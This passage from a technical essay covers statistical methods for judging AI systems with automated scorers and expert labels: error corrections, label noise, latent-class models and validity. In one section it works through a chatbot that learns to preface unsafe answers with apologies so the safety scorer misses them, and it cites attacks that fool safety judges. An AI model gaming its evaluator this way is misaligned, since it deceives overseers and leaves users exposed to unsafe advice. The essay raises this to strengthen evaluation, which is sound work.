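| Bias with a random calibration set | Small, but larger with few labels | None | Almost none |
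| Bias with added failures | None if they are typical | Yes | Yes |
| Interval with a weak scorer | Very wide | Can be wider than labels alone | About as wide as labels alone |
| Labels for each new system | Not needed if error rates carry over | Needed | Needed |

PPI++ is the best choice for judging a single system when the calibration set is random. Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the evaluator can't get a random sample of the system's own outputs. Its two error rates also show what is wrong with a scorer, unlike PPI++'s λ.

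### How many expert labels to collect

The next table extends the worked case to other calibration sets. It shows the true failure rate at which a system has a 50% chance of passing, so figures closer to 10% are better. The scorer marks 5,000 outputs, and a tenth of the expert-labelled outputs are failures.

| Expert labels | Labels alone | Feng and colleagues' test | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
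| 200 | 6.5% | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| 2,000 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 9.1% |

With 100 labels, a system that fails 7% of the time has less than a 50% chance of passing a 10% limit, even with PPI++. A developer who expects a narrow pass should plan for at least 500 labels.

Stricter limits require even more labels. Suppose the pass mark is a 1% failure rate, a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% should have an even chance of passing, and the scorer can mark an unlimited number of outputs. A test using expert labels alone would require about 1,100 expert-labelled outputs, PPI++ about 930, and Feng and colleagues' test about 7,200. Their test would require so many because most of the scorer's flags would be false alarms, and the evaluator would have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the scorer marked only 5,000 outputs, the sampling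 error in its reported rate would be too large for their test to give this system an even chance, however many expert labels the evaluator collected. These figures rely on normal approximations, which are rough when a set contains only about ten failures.

When the labelled set is very small, the corrected pass mark can be far off. Feng and colleagues describe four samples of 25 labelled tweets, all with the same classifier and judge. The judge's estimated false positive rate was 53%, 0%, 16% and 8%. In the sample with 53%, the correction raised the pass mark from 30% to 67%. The judge flagged 45% of the tweets in the large set, so the classifier passed even though its actual error rate was 41%. The researchers picked these samples to show how tests can disagree, so they are not typical, but an evaluator with only 25 labels could not tell which kind of sample they had.

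The mix of labels also matters if the evaluator uses Rogan–Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests starting with a pilot of about ten failures and ten acceptable outputs, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In the worked case, the best split of 500 labels is about 66 failures and 434 acceptable outputs, which is hardly better than 50 and 450. The split would matter more for the health chatbot, because nearly all of the uncertainty about the judge's errors comes from measuring its true positive rate on only 32 unsafe answers.

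Finding more unsafe answers is difficult because nobody knows which answers are unsafe until a doctor has read them. The developer can't send the doctors only the answers that the judge flagged. The judge has already caught every unsafe answer in that group, so its measured true positive rate would be 100%.

The calibration set must also be separate from the data that the evaluator used to choose the scorer. If an evaluator tries ten scorers on the same 500 labels and keeps the one with the lowest error rates, those rates will be low partly by luck, and the test will produce false passes more often than its stated rate. Feng and colleagues recommend using a separate set to choose the scorer or, failing that, applying a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

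### What the coefficient predicts

None of these methods requires the scorer to reach a minimum coefficient. PPI++ gives a valid estimate with a scorer that is barely better than chance, as long as the calibration set is random and not too small. But the coefficient does predict how many expert labels the scorer will save. With m expert labels and n machine-scored outputs, Chen and colleagues' variance formula for PPI++ reduces, at the best λ, to:

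variance = [p(1 − p)/m] × [1 − phi² × n/(n + m)]

The first bracket is the variance from expert labels alone, and the second is the share that remains after using the scorer. In the worked case, phi² is 0.56 and n/(n + m) is 0.91, so the variance falls by about half, and 500 labels with the scorer give about the same precision as 1,000 without it. For average scores on a scale, the square of Pearson's correlation replaces phi².

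The following table shows how many labels would match the precision of 1,000 labels without a scorer, if the number of machine-scored outputs were unlimited:

| Phi | With PPI++ | With Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 | 10,100 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 0.7 | 510 | 1,040 |
| 0.8 | 360 | 560 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 230 |

Rogan–Gladen starts to save labels when phi² exceeds one half, or phi exceeds about 0.71. Feng and colleagues' condition reduces to the same value for a system exactly at the pass mark. This value is close to the customary minimum of 0.70, and it justifies that number better than the reasons testing companies gave. But it applies to only one method, and PPI++ has no such threshold. With PPI++, a scorer with a phi of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels, which may be worthwhile if each label takes a doctor ten minutes.

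Phi falls as failures become rarer, so the evaluator has to measure it on a random sample of the outputs under test to predict how many labels the scorer will save. In the worked case, the scorer can save 72% of the labels when half of the outputs fail, 56% when 10% fail and 23% when 2% fail. It therefore saves the smallest share of labels on the safest systems, which already need the most labels because their failures are rare.

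## What if the expert labels are wrong too?

The corrections in the last section assume the expert labels are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calls the human label the "true label". Chen and colleagues say, more accurately, that they estimate the average human label. A corrected failure rate estimates the rate the experts would have reported if they had marked every output, so it still reflects the experts' mistakes.

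### How 10% becomes 12.5%

Take the scorer from the worked case, with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and a system that truly fails 10% of the time. One expert labels each output in the calibration set. Experts catch 80% of real failures and wrongly flag 5% of acceptable outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated to the scorer's. These are the expected counts for 4,000 outputs:

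| | Real failures | Acceptable outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flags | 320 | 180 | 500 |
| Expert and scorer both flag | 288 | 9 | 297 |
| Expert doesn't flag | 80 | 3,420 | 3,500 |
| Only the scorer flags | 72 | 171 | 243 |

Measured against the expert's labels, the scorer's true positive rate is 297/500 = 0.59 and its false positive rate is 243/3,500 = 0.07. Both rates make the scorer look less accurate than it is, because some of the expert's labels are wrong. More than a third of the expert's flags are on acceptable outputs, most of which the scorer does not flag, and 72 of the scorer's 243 apparent false positives are real failures that the expert missed.

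The scorer flags 13.5% of the outputs, which the Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts to (13.5 − 6.9)/(59.4 − 6.9) = 12.5%. Prediction-powered inference gives the same figure, and so do the expert labels, which flag 500 of 4,000 outputs. With a pass mark of 12%, the system fails even though it deserves to pass. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 12.5%, without correcting the error.

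Expert errors can also make a system look better than it is. The experts report a failure rate of 5% plus 0.75 times the true rate, which is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. If the maximum allowed failure rate is 30%, a system that fails 32% of the time would be measured at 29% and pass. The errors matter most when the limit is strict, because even a system that never fails would be measured at 5%.

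In a real evaluation, nobody has the two middle columns of the table. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 102 claims, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that a human annotator considered supported. The researchers think the model was applying a stricter rule about overstated claims. A correction would count all 12 as false alarms, regardless of whether the model or the annotator was right.

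### Correcting the experts' errors

An evaluator who knows the experts' error rates can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the experts themselves, which gives (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 10%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover the scorer's own rates as well. Let F be the number of real failures that the scorer flags, and A the number of acceptable outputs that it flags. The experts flag 80% of F and 5% of A, so:

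0.80 × F + 0.05 × A = 297

0.20 × F + 0.95 × A = 243

The solution is F = 360 and A = 180, or 90% of the 400 failures and 5% of the 3,600 acceptable outputs. To learn the experts' error rates, the evaluator needs some outputs whose status is certain, such as answers where a pharmacist has inserted a wrong dose.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes a simpler approach, which it credits to Greenberg and Jekel. The evaluator measures the false positive rate where failures are rare and the true positive rate where they are common. In a set with 2% real failures, the scorer's measured false positive rate is 0.054, because the experts have few failures to miss. In a set with 90% real failures, its measured true positive rate is 0.89. With these two rates, the corrected failure rate is 9.7%. It is hard to find a set made up mostly of failures that are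 as difficult to spot as the system's own.

### Majority votes

Suppose instead that three experts label every output in the calibration set and the evaluator takes the majority label. If the experts err independently, the majority catches a failure when at least two of them do:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The majority vote wrongly flags an acceptable output with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007. The measured failure rate is therefore 0.896 × 10% + 0.007 × 90%, or about 9.6%, and the system passes. The vote is still slightly lenient, since a system that truly fails 12.5% of the time would have a measured rate of 11.8% and also pass.

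A majority vote corrects only the mistakes that experts make independently. Suppose that 4% of acceptable answers are correct but so blunt that every expert marks them unsafe. Each expert also makes independent false alarms, which bring their total false-alarm rate to 5%, as before. The majority now wrongly flags just over 4% of acceptable answers and flags 12.6% of all answers, slightly more than a single expert does. With an unlimited number of experts, that 12.6% would rise to 13.6%, because the panel would catch every failure and still flag every blunt answer.

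### Adjudication

Many projects ask a senior expert to settle disputed labels. Usually two experts label each output and the adjudicator sees only the cases where they differ. If the two err independently and the adjudicator is always right, this gives 9.8% in the example. With the blunt answers, 4,000 outputs divide roughly like this:

| Experts' labels | Outputs | Real failures among them |
|---|---|---|
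| Both flag | 400 | 256 |
| They disagree | 200 | 128 |
| Neither flags | 3,400 | 16 |

An adjudicator who reviews only the 200 disagreements finds 128 failures. Adding the 400 outputs that both experts flagged gives 528, or 13.2%, but this total still includes 144 blunt answers that both experts wrongly flagged. If the adjudicator also reviews a random 100 of the 400, she will overturn about 36, and multiplying by four gives an estimate of 144. The 16 failures that both experts missed are harder to estimate. A random tenth of the 3,400 outputs that both experts passed would contain one or two of them, and each would count as ten in the estimate.

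Chew and Williams (2026) turn this into a general method in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. The adjudicator can concentrate on disagreements, but every labelled output must have a known, nonzero chance of review. The method then uses the adjudicator's labels to correct the experts' labels, and the experts' labels to correct the scorer's.

Each simulated set had 50,000 items, about 43% of them positive. Two coders labelled a random tenth of the items, and an adjudicator reviewed a quarter of those, or a tenth in the hardest of three scenarios. When the correction took the coders' combined label as the truth, its average error was below one percentage point, probably because misses and false alarms nearly cancel at a rate of 43%. They wouldn't if failures were rare. Even with that small average error, its 95% intervals contained the true rate in only 82%, 57% and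 43% of runs in the three scenarios. The new method's intervals contained it in 94% to 95% of runs. They were 19% narrower than intervals from the adjudicated labels alone in the easiest scenario, but no narrower in the hardest.

The adjudicator can also be wrong, and the corrected rate then includes her bias. Chew and Williams define the truth as the label that the adjudication procedure would give, so their guarantee holds only relative to that label.

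### Estimating every error rate at once

Latent-class models do without a perfect reference. They treat the true status of each output as a hidden (latent) class and every rater, including the scorer, as fallible. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known version for patient records. It alternates between two estimates:

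1. Start with a guess at each output's probability of being a failure, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and estimate the overall failure rate and each rater's true and false positive rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate each output's probability, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

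The marks from two experts and a scorer are enough on their own to estimate how often each one is wrong. Three raters can produce eight patterns of flags, and because the shares of the patterns add up to 100%, they provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns to solve for, which are the failure rate and two error rates for each rater.

One expert and one scorer provide only three numbers for estimating five unknowns. Hui and Walter solve this problem for medical tests by applying two tests to two populations with different rates of disease. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six numbers and six unknowns.

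Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. The study that supplied the sanatorium data also reported results for 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis, and Mantoux missed 3.0% of them and Tine 3.3%. These rates are close to the model's estimates, but they come from the same study as much of the model's data, and because all these patients had the disease, they can't be used to check the estimates of false positives. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests hardly fit that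 description.

For an AI evaluation, the two populations could be the outputs of a strong chatbot and a weak one. But the weak chatbot's failures may be cruder and easier to spot, and then the raters' error rates would differ between the two. The evaluator also has to assume that raters do better than chance, because the model fits the marks equally well with "failure" and "acceptable" swapped throughout. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid–Skene model to the verdicts of language-model judges, chooses the version that agrees with the majority vote.

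### When raters make the same mistakes

These models assume that raters' errors are independent given the true status of the output. If two raters agree more often than their separate error rates would predict, the model can only attribute the extra agreement to both being right. The table shows what a latent-class model would estimate from unlimited data on two experts and the scorer. In every row, the true failure rate is 10%, each expert's true and false positive rates are 80% and 5%, and the scorer's are 90% and 5%.

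| Who flags the blunt answers | Estimated failure rate | Experts' estimated rates | Scorer's estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 10% | 80% and 5% | 90% and 5% |
| Both experts | 15.6% | 80% and 0% | 59% and 5% |
| Both experts and the scorer | 13.3% | 87% and 1% | 94% and 1% |

If only the experts overreact to blunt answers, the model counts those answers as failures that the scorer missed. As a result, the experts seem never to raise a false alarm, and a good scorer seems to miss 41% of failures. If the scorer overreacts too, all three raters seem better than they are. In both cases, the system fails the 12% pass mark.

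Shared misses are more dangerous in a safety test. Suppose a system fails 14% of the time, but 4 of those 14 percentage points are fluent, confident answers that both the experts and the scorer wrongly accept. The marks don't show these failures, so the model's estimate is 10% and the system passes. Language models do share blind spots. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked whether other models' outputs were valid. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid outputs, and only 2% were caught by every model.

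### Latent-class models with language-model judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another and a related reasoning task, and the reference for each item was the majority label of 100 people. On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right on 72% of items. Judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap on any dataset, even with access to the correct labels.

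The nine judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes by the earlier formula for correlated judges, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. This comparison favors the humans because it counts departures from the human majority as errors, so it can't detect a bias that most people share.

Asking one judge repeatedly causes the same problem, but worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) at Google had seven open models judge 250 answers ten times each, with three different prompts. On the 150 answers from a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten runs carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. A latent-class model that assumed the runs were independent treated their agreement as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of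 model, prompt and dataset, and its 95% interval for the false acceptance rate never contained the value computed from human labels.

Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between runs. On the balanced dataset, the intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the correct value in 90% of settings, but their average width was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated share of correct answers was off by an average of 2.7 percentage points even with the most accurate judges, and by 33.5 points with the least accurate. Revealing the human labels for a tenth of the items reduced the error considerably, although the researchers picked those items in a way that made the sample unusually representative.

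Other researchers try to model the dependence directly. *CARE* (2026) allows for hidden factors besides quality that influence several judges at once, and Kohli cites it as reducing aggregation error by up to 25%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) drops the independence assumption and lists every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the votes. This is safer, but it gives the evaluator a range of possible failure rates instead of a single rate.

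*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that an evaluator with no expert labels can still rank systems from pass-fail marks if the judge beats chance and has the same error rates on every system. A ranking is not enough to decide whether a system meets a fixed pass mark. But the paper also gives practical advice that applies to pass marks, which is to vary the assumptions about the judges and see whether the conclusion changes.

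For the running example, suppose the evaluator believes only that an expert catches 70% to 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% to 7% of acceptable outputs. A reported failure rate of 12.5% from single experts could then mean a true rate from 6.6% to 14.2%, so the system could be on either side of a 12% pass mark. A reported rate of 9.6% from three independent experts would mean a true rate from 8.6% to just under 12%, so the system would pass across the whole range. This check takes little work, and I would trust it more than a latent-class estimate whose independence assumption nobody has tested.

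### When the experts apply different standards

Everything above assumes that each output has a true status, which experts sometimes get wrong. If doctors disagree about what counts as unsafe, neither a majority vote nor a latent-class model can settle the question, and both will count the smaller camp's disagreements as errors. In the earlier chatbot example, both camps of doctors fail 4 answers in 100, and the stricter camp fails another 6.

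One solution is to report a verdict under each standard. With an automated scorer, this requires two sets of expert labels and two corrections, because the same mark from the scorer can be right under one standard and wrong under the other. A scorer that flags exactly the four undisputed answers has a true positive rate of 100% under the lenient standard and 40% under the strict one.

The other solution is to define the pass mark by the share of raters who object. With two equal camps, a randomly chosen doctor objects to 7% of this chatbot's answers. An evaluator can estimate that figure by having one randomly chosen doctor rate each answer, without assuming who is right. Under this definition, the 12.5% in the first example is the correct result, and the system should fail a 12% limit.

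A rule such as "an answer fails if any of three doctors objects" is riskier because it counts slips as well as principled objections. If each doctor independently flags 5% of acceptable answers by mistake, about 14% of acceptable answers will fail.

An average of 7% could also come from a few answers that all doctors reject or from a larger number that half of them reject, so the evaluator should publish how the doctors split on each answer. Forcing doctors to choose a label can hide that split. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that when raters must choose the better of two answers, no one can tell from their choices how many pairs were really ties. Letting doctors mark an answer as "defensible either way" avoids the equivalent problem in a safety test.

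Ignoring disagreement between raters can also lead evaluators to choose the wrong LLM judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that the usual practice of reducing several ratings to one label can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than the one another method would pick.

Whichever definition the evaluator chooses, the result depends on the raters, and *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) sensibly advises against quoting any absolute rate without naming the raters. The average share of objections at least changes gradually with the make-up of the panel, whereas a majority label changes suddenly when the stricter camp passes one half. If the stricter camp grows from half of the doctors to three quarters, the average share rises from 7% to 8.5%.

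## What does a high coefficient leave unproved?

At best, a high coefficient shows that the scorer marks these outputs much as these experts would. A decision to release a system rests on a longer argument. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea of construct validity, the extent to which a test captures a trait that nobody can observe directly. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, recount how Samuel Messick later treated every other kind of validity evidence, including correlation with a criterion, as part of construct validity. Michael Kane, another specialist in testing, turned this view into a procedure in which the evaluator writes out each inference between the mark and the decision, then looks for evidence for each one. For the health chatbot, the inferences are roughly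 these:

1. The judge's marks on these answers are the right marks.
2. The failure rate on these 4,000 prompts is close to the rate on all prompts of the same kind.
3. The rate on test prompts is close to the rate for real users.
4. A chatbot with a rate below 5% is safe enough to release.

The 0.74 correlation between the judge and the doctors supports only the first inference, and only if the doctors rated the right thing.

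### Experts can rate the wrong thing

Researchers usually defend a language-model judge with evidence of convergent validity, meaning that its scores correlate with an established measure of the same thing, in this case human ratings. This is good evidence only if the human ratings are valid, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that they often are not. According to the reviews it cites, researchers who collect human ratings of AI-written text often leave their criteria undefined, give annotators vague instructions, or reuse benchmarks built for other tasks.

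Their main example is SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to validate judges. One of its criteria is fluency. Three later papers asked judges to rate fluency on the same data, but not in the same way:

| Rater | Definition of fluency | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Original annotators | Individual sentences are well written and grammatical | Five summaries at once, 1 to 5 |
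| Judge in the first paper | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure | One summary at a time, 1 to 3 |
| Judge in the second paper | The original definition, with "disfluency" as the lowest mark | One summary at a time, 1 to 5 or 1 to 100 |
| Judge in the third paper | None | Two summaries compared, or one scored from 1 to 10 |

A judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings of one criterion even if the judge is measuring another. Suppose annotators' ratings of fluency and relevance have a correlation of 0.80, because good summaries tend to be both fluent and relevant. A judge that ignored fluency and reproduced the relevance ratings exactly would have a correlation of 0.80 with the fluency ratings and would pass a threshold of 0.70. Real judges could easily make this kind of mistake, since Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that language models often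 confuse the two criteria. An evaluator who has both sets of human ratings can check whether the judge's fluency scores correlate more strongly with the fluency ratings than with the relevance ratings. Psychologists call this a test of discriminant validity.

Few researchers look beyond convergent validity. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from leading social science journals and found 27 that used language models to measure a social concept, in 50 measurement tasks. For 39 of the tasks, the researchers using the model compared its output with some reference, and for 8 they reported no validation. In 29 tasks they defined the concept only with a word or short phrase, such as "offensive". When the reference came from an off-the-shelf text-analysis program, most of them hadn't checked whether that program worked on their own material,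 so agreement with it was weak evidence.

Human ratings can also reflect what raters have heard about a system. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 162 people each worked with one of six language models on three tasks, after reading a page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Before starting, those who read the overselling page rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who read the underselling page. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on the model, not the description. The result applies less to doctors who mark anonymous answers, because these users thought they could identify the product, but it is a good reason to hide the system's name from expert raters too.

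The best reply to the objection is to collect other evidence. Alaa and colleagues propose testing medical benchmarks against hospital records. An evaluator would match each written test case with similar real patients and check whether a model that diagnoses the cases correctly also diagnoses the patients correctly. In their first experiments with clinical data, they found significant gaps in the validity of popular benchmarks. They also recommend checking coverage, as psychologists did for a common depression questionnaire. The questionnaire fully covered six of the nine official diagnostic criteria, partly covered two and left out agitation. The developer of the health chatbot could list the ways advice can harm a patient and check the doctors' instructions against that list.

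Evidence from outcomes has problems too, because most of it arrives after release, serious harm may be too rare to measure, and hospital records contain errors. The objection is also much weaker if the developer claims only that "doctors would call fewer than 5% of these answers unsafe," since the doctors' labels are all the evidence that claim needs. A claim that the chatbot is safe for patients does need evidence about patients.

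### The same scorer can err differently on another system

An evaluator can reuse a scorer's error rates for later systems only if the scorer's marks depend on whether an output is really a failure, not on which system wrote it. Systems differ in style, length and the kinds of mistakes they make, so this condition needs testing.

The scorer in the worked case caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable outputs. If a new chatbot also fails 10% of the time, but its failures are subtler and the scorer catches only 60% of them, the scorer flags 10.5% of the outputs. Correcting with the old error rates gives (10.5 − 5)/85 = 6.5%, so the chatbot wrongly passes a limit of 8%. The error is larger with a poor scorer, because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is then small.

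In his MMLU-Pro experiment, Fiedler also tested what happens when two systems share one calibration set. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B minus that of Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | TPR − FPR for Gemma | TPR − FPR for Qwen | True difference | Uncorrected | Corrected with shared calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
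| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |

Gemma was slightly better in both subjects, but every estimate in the last two columns has the wrong sign and a 95% interval that excludes zero. The shared correction increased the error in all four cases.

In biology, an evaluator could have predicted the problem, since both judges were clearly worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. In maths, the 95% intervals for the difference in TPR − FPR included zero, but Mistral Large's interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, so a large difference was still possible. Fiedler therefore regards an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration data.

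Fiedler advises measuring the judge's error rates separately on each system and reporting TPR − FPR, and the difference between systems, with confidence intervals. This weakens the main attraction of the Rogan–Gladen correction, because an evaluator needs labels from every system to check whether labels from only some of them would be enough. If the judge's error rates prove stable across a group of systems, the evaluator can still save some labeling by reusing them in later tests of that group. PPI++ does not avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that if its calibration labels come from a different system, the only weight that removes the bias turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

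These tests measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions with two fairly small models, so the errors may be larger or smaller in other evaluations. The same problem would still occur, because any correction that uses error rates measured elsewhere is wrong when the actual rates differ.

### Judges and their own model families

A judge may favour outputs from its own model family. Morabito and colleagues checked for this because GPT-5 had marked all their participants' work, some of it produced with help from GPT models and some with help from Claude models. For each task, three members of their lab scored 54 submissions without knowing which model had helped produce them.

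| | GPT family | Claude family |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between judge and human average | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Judge's mean score, out of 5 | 3.85 | 3.56 |
| Human mean score | 3.52 | 3.40 |

GPT-5 scored both model families higher than the human raters did, by 0.33 points for GPT and 0.15 for Claude. The difference of 0.18 points is in the direction self-preference would produce, but its p-value is 0.07. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.38, so the true bias could be zero or twice as large as the one observed.

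Morabito and colleagues treat the judge's agreement with people as notably stronger for Claude, where the correlation was significant (0.48), than for GPT, where it wasn't (0.18). This difference in significance doesn't show that the correlations themselves differ. The published p-values imply about 27 submissions per family, and at that sample size Fisher's z-test gives a p-value of about 0.23 for the gap between the two correlations.

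They also point out that adding model family to their main analysis changed almost nothing. This is a fair defence of their experiment, because each description was equally common in both families, so a bias towards one family would largely cancel out. The bias would not cancel out when one system's score is compared with a pass mark. If the pass mark were an average of 3.6, the GPT work would pass when scored by the judge and fail when scored by the human raters.

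The judge's agreement with people varied more between tasks than between families. The correlation was 0.58 for matching a target image, 0.17 for writing a message to a recruiter and 0.16 for inventing funny acronyms. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge did about as well as a person, because its overall average of 0.30 matched the human raters' agreement with each other. That comparison favors the judge, since only its figure uses the average of three raters. The formula for the human-like ceiling puts a fourth rater's correlation with that average at about 0.50, 0.39 and 0.33 on the three tasks. The judge beat that on images but reached only about half of it on the other two, so an evaluator who validated it only on images would have trusted it too much elsewhere.

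This also affects the paper's main result, that GPT-5's quality scores didn't predict how much users' impressions changed, while met expectations did. After correction for the raters' noise, these scores correlate with true quality at only about 0.4 on a typical task. A real link between quality and impressions would therefore appear less than half as strong as it is, although averaging the three tasks reduces this effect somewhat.

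Judges don't always favour models from their own family. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B underrated a model from its own family, relative to Qwen, almost as much as Mistral Large did. Still, Caban sensibly recommends using judges from at least two providers and reporting how well they agree across families. This would expose biases that differ between families, but not errors that judges from different providers share, which Hossain and colleagues found to be common among frontier models.

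### Optimising for the scorer

The scorer errors discussed so far arise by accident from differences in style and subject. They become more dangerous when developers use the scores to train a system or choose between its versions, because training and selection then reward whatever the scorer overrates.

Choosing the version with the lowest reported failure rate can be enough to pass one that should fail. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a chatbot, whose true failure rates average 10% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The scorer is right on average, but its error for each version is random, also with a standard deviation of one point. Across versions, the correlation between reported and true rates is 0.71. The version with the lowest reported rate will have a reported rate of about 6.8% and a true rate of about 8.4%. If the pass mark is 8%, that version will pass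 when it should fail. More test prompts wouldn't help, because the error comes from how the scorer rates that version's answers.

Training can change the scorer's error rates much more. The first row of the next table shows the scorer and system from the worked case. In the second row, the chatbot discards any answer that the scorer flags and generates another, with the same odds of failure. In the third, it learns to open unsafe answers with an apology that usually causes the scorer to misjudge them.

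| | True failure rate | Failures the scorer flags | Reported rate | Corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% | 13.5% | 10% |
| Retries flagged answers | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | Below zero |
| Learns to apologise | 12% | 30% | 8.0% | 3.5% |

Retrying makes the chatbot much safer, but the scorer can't measure the remaining failures because it misses all of them. The evaluator would at least be able to tell that something was wrong, because the corrected rate would be impossible. Learning to apologise makes the chatbot worse while both measured rates improve, and neither rate looks odd. A coefficient from before training would be equally reassuring in both cases.

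There is good evidence that AI judges have such weaknesses. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to the wording of harmful outputs made some safety judges classify up to 100% of them as harmless. In other work they cite, adding an apology to unsafe text could have the same effect, and researchers raised a model's scores by adapting its answers to the judge's preferences. They also describe preference leakage, in which a judge gives inflated scores to a model trained on data from another model closely related to the judge. The inflation is larger when the judge and the model that produced the data are more similar.

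Most of these results come from deliberate attempts to mislead a judge, and the 100% figure is the worst case. They show what a system could exploit, but not how much ordinary training would lead it to do so. Chehbouni and colleagues say that nobody has thoroughly investigated how much contamination inflates judges' results on popular benchmarks. How quickly a coefficient falls during training probably depends on the scorer and the method and length of training, so a developer has little basis for lowering every coefficient by a standard amount.

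A developer can avoid relying on the old coefficient by having experts rate a fresh random sample of the final system's outputs. PPI++ then remains valid, because it doesn't assume that the scorer's earlier error rates still hold. The scorer could reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to 56% before training, but by only about 9% after the chatbot learns to apologise, and not at all after it learns to retry. Running the final test with a different scorer from the one used in training should also help, as long as the two don't miss the same problems.

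### When scoring is one stage of several

Many tests of AI agents have more stages than the chatbot example. A program may generate the tasks, a language model may play the customer, and a scorer may then mark the conversation. Caban writes that "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion", and here even a perfect scorer can't make the test realistic if no real customer would have had that conversation.

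He proposes an upper limit on the validity of the whole evaluation:

V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulation) × V(judgement)

V(tasks) is 1 minus the total variation distance between the tasks in the test and the ideal mix of tasks. That distance is the share of tasks that would have to change for the two to match. V(simulation) is the intraclass correlation between an agent's results with simulated users and with real ones. V(judgement) is an agreement statistic such as alpha. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, the limit is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. Caban advises against using scores for important deployment decisions without independent validation if the limit is 0.50 or lower, and recommends redesigning the test if the limit is 0.30 or lower.

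He calls the formula heuristic and says he hasn't proved it. His argument for it is an analogy with signals that lose quality at each step of a transmission. He is right that problems at different stages can compound, but the formula's use of multiplication is unsound.

Correlations do multiply in one special case. Suppose simulated results have a correlation of 0.80 with real results, and scores have a correlation of 0.75 with simulated results. If the scorer's errors are unrelated to everything that the simulation got wrong, the correlation between scores and real results is exactly 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Without that assumption, it can lie anywhere in this range:

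0.60 ± √[(1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.75²)] = 0.20 to 1.00

The product isn't an upper limit, because the true correlation exceeds it when errors at the two stages offset each other. For example, simulated customers may be too easy to satisfy while the scorer is too strict in just those conversations. Caban warns that the true correlation may fall below the product when models from one provider handle every stage, but he doesn't account for offsetting errors.

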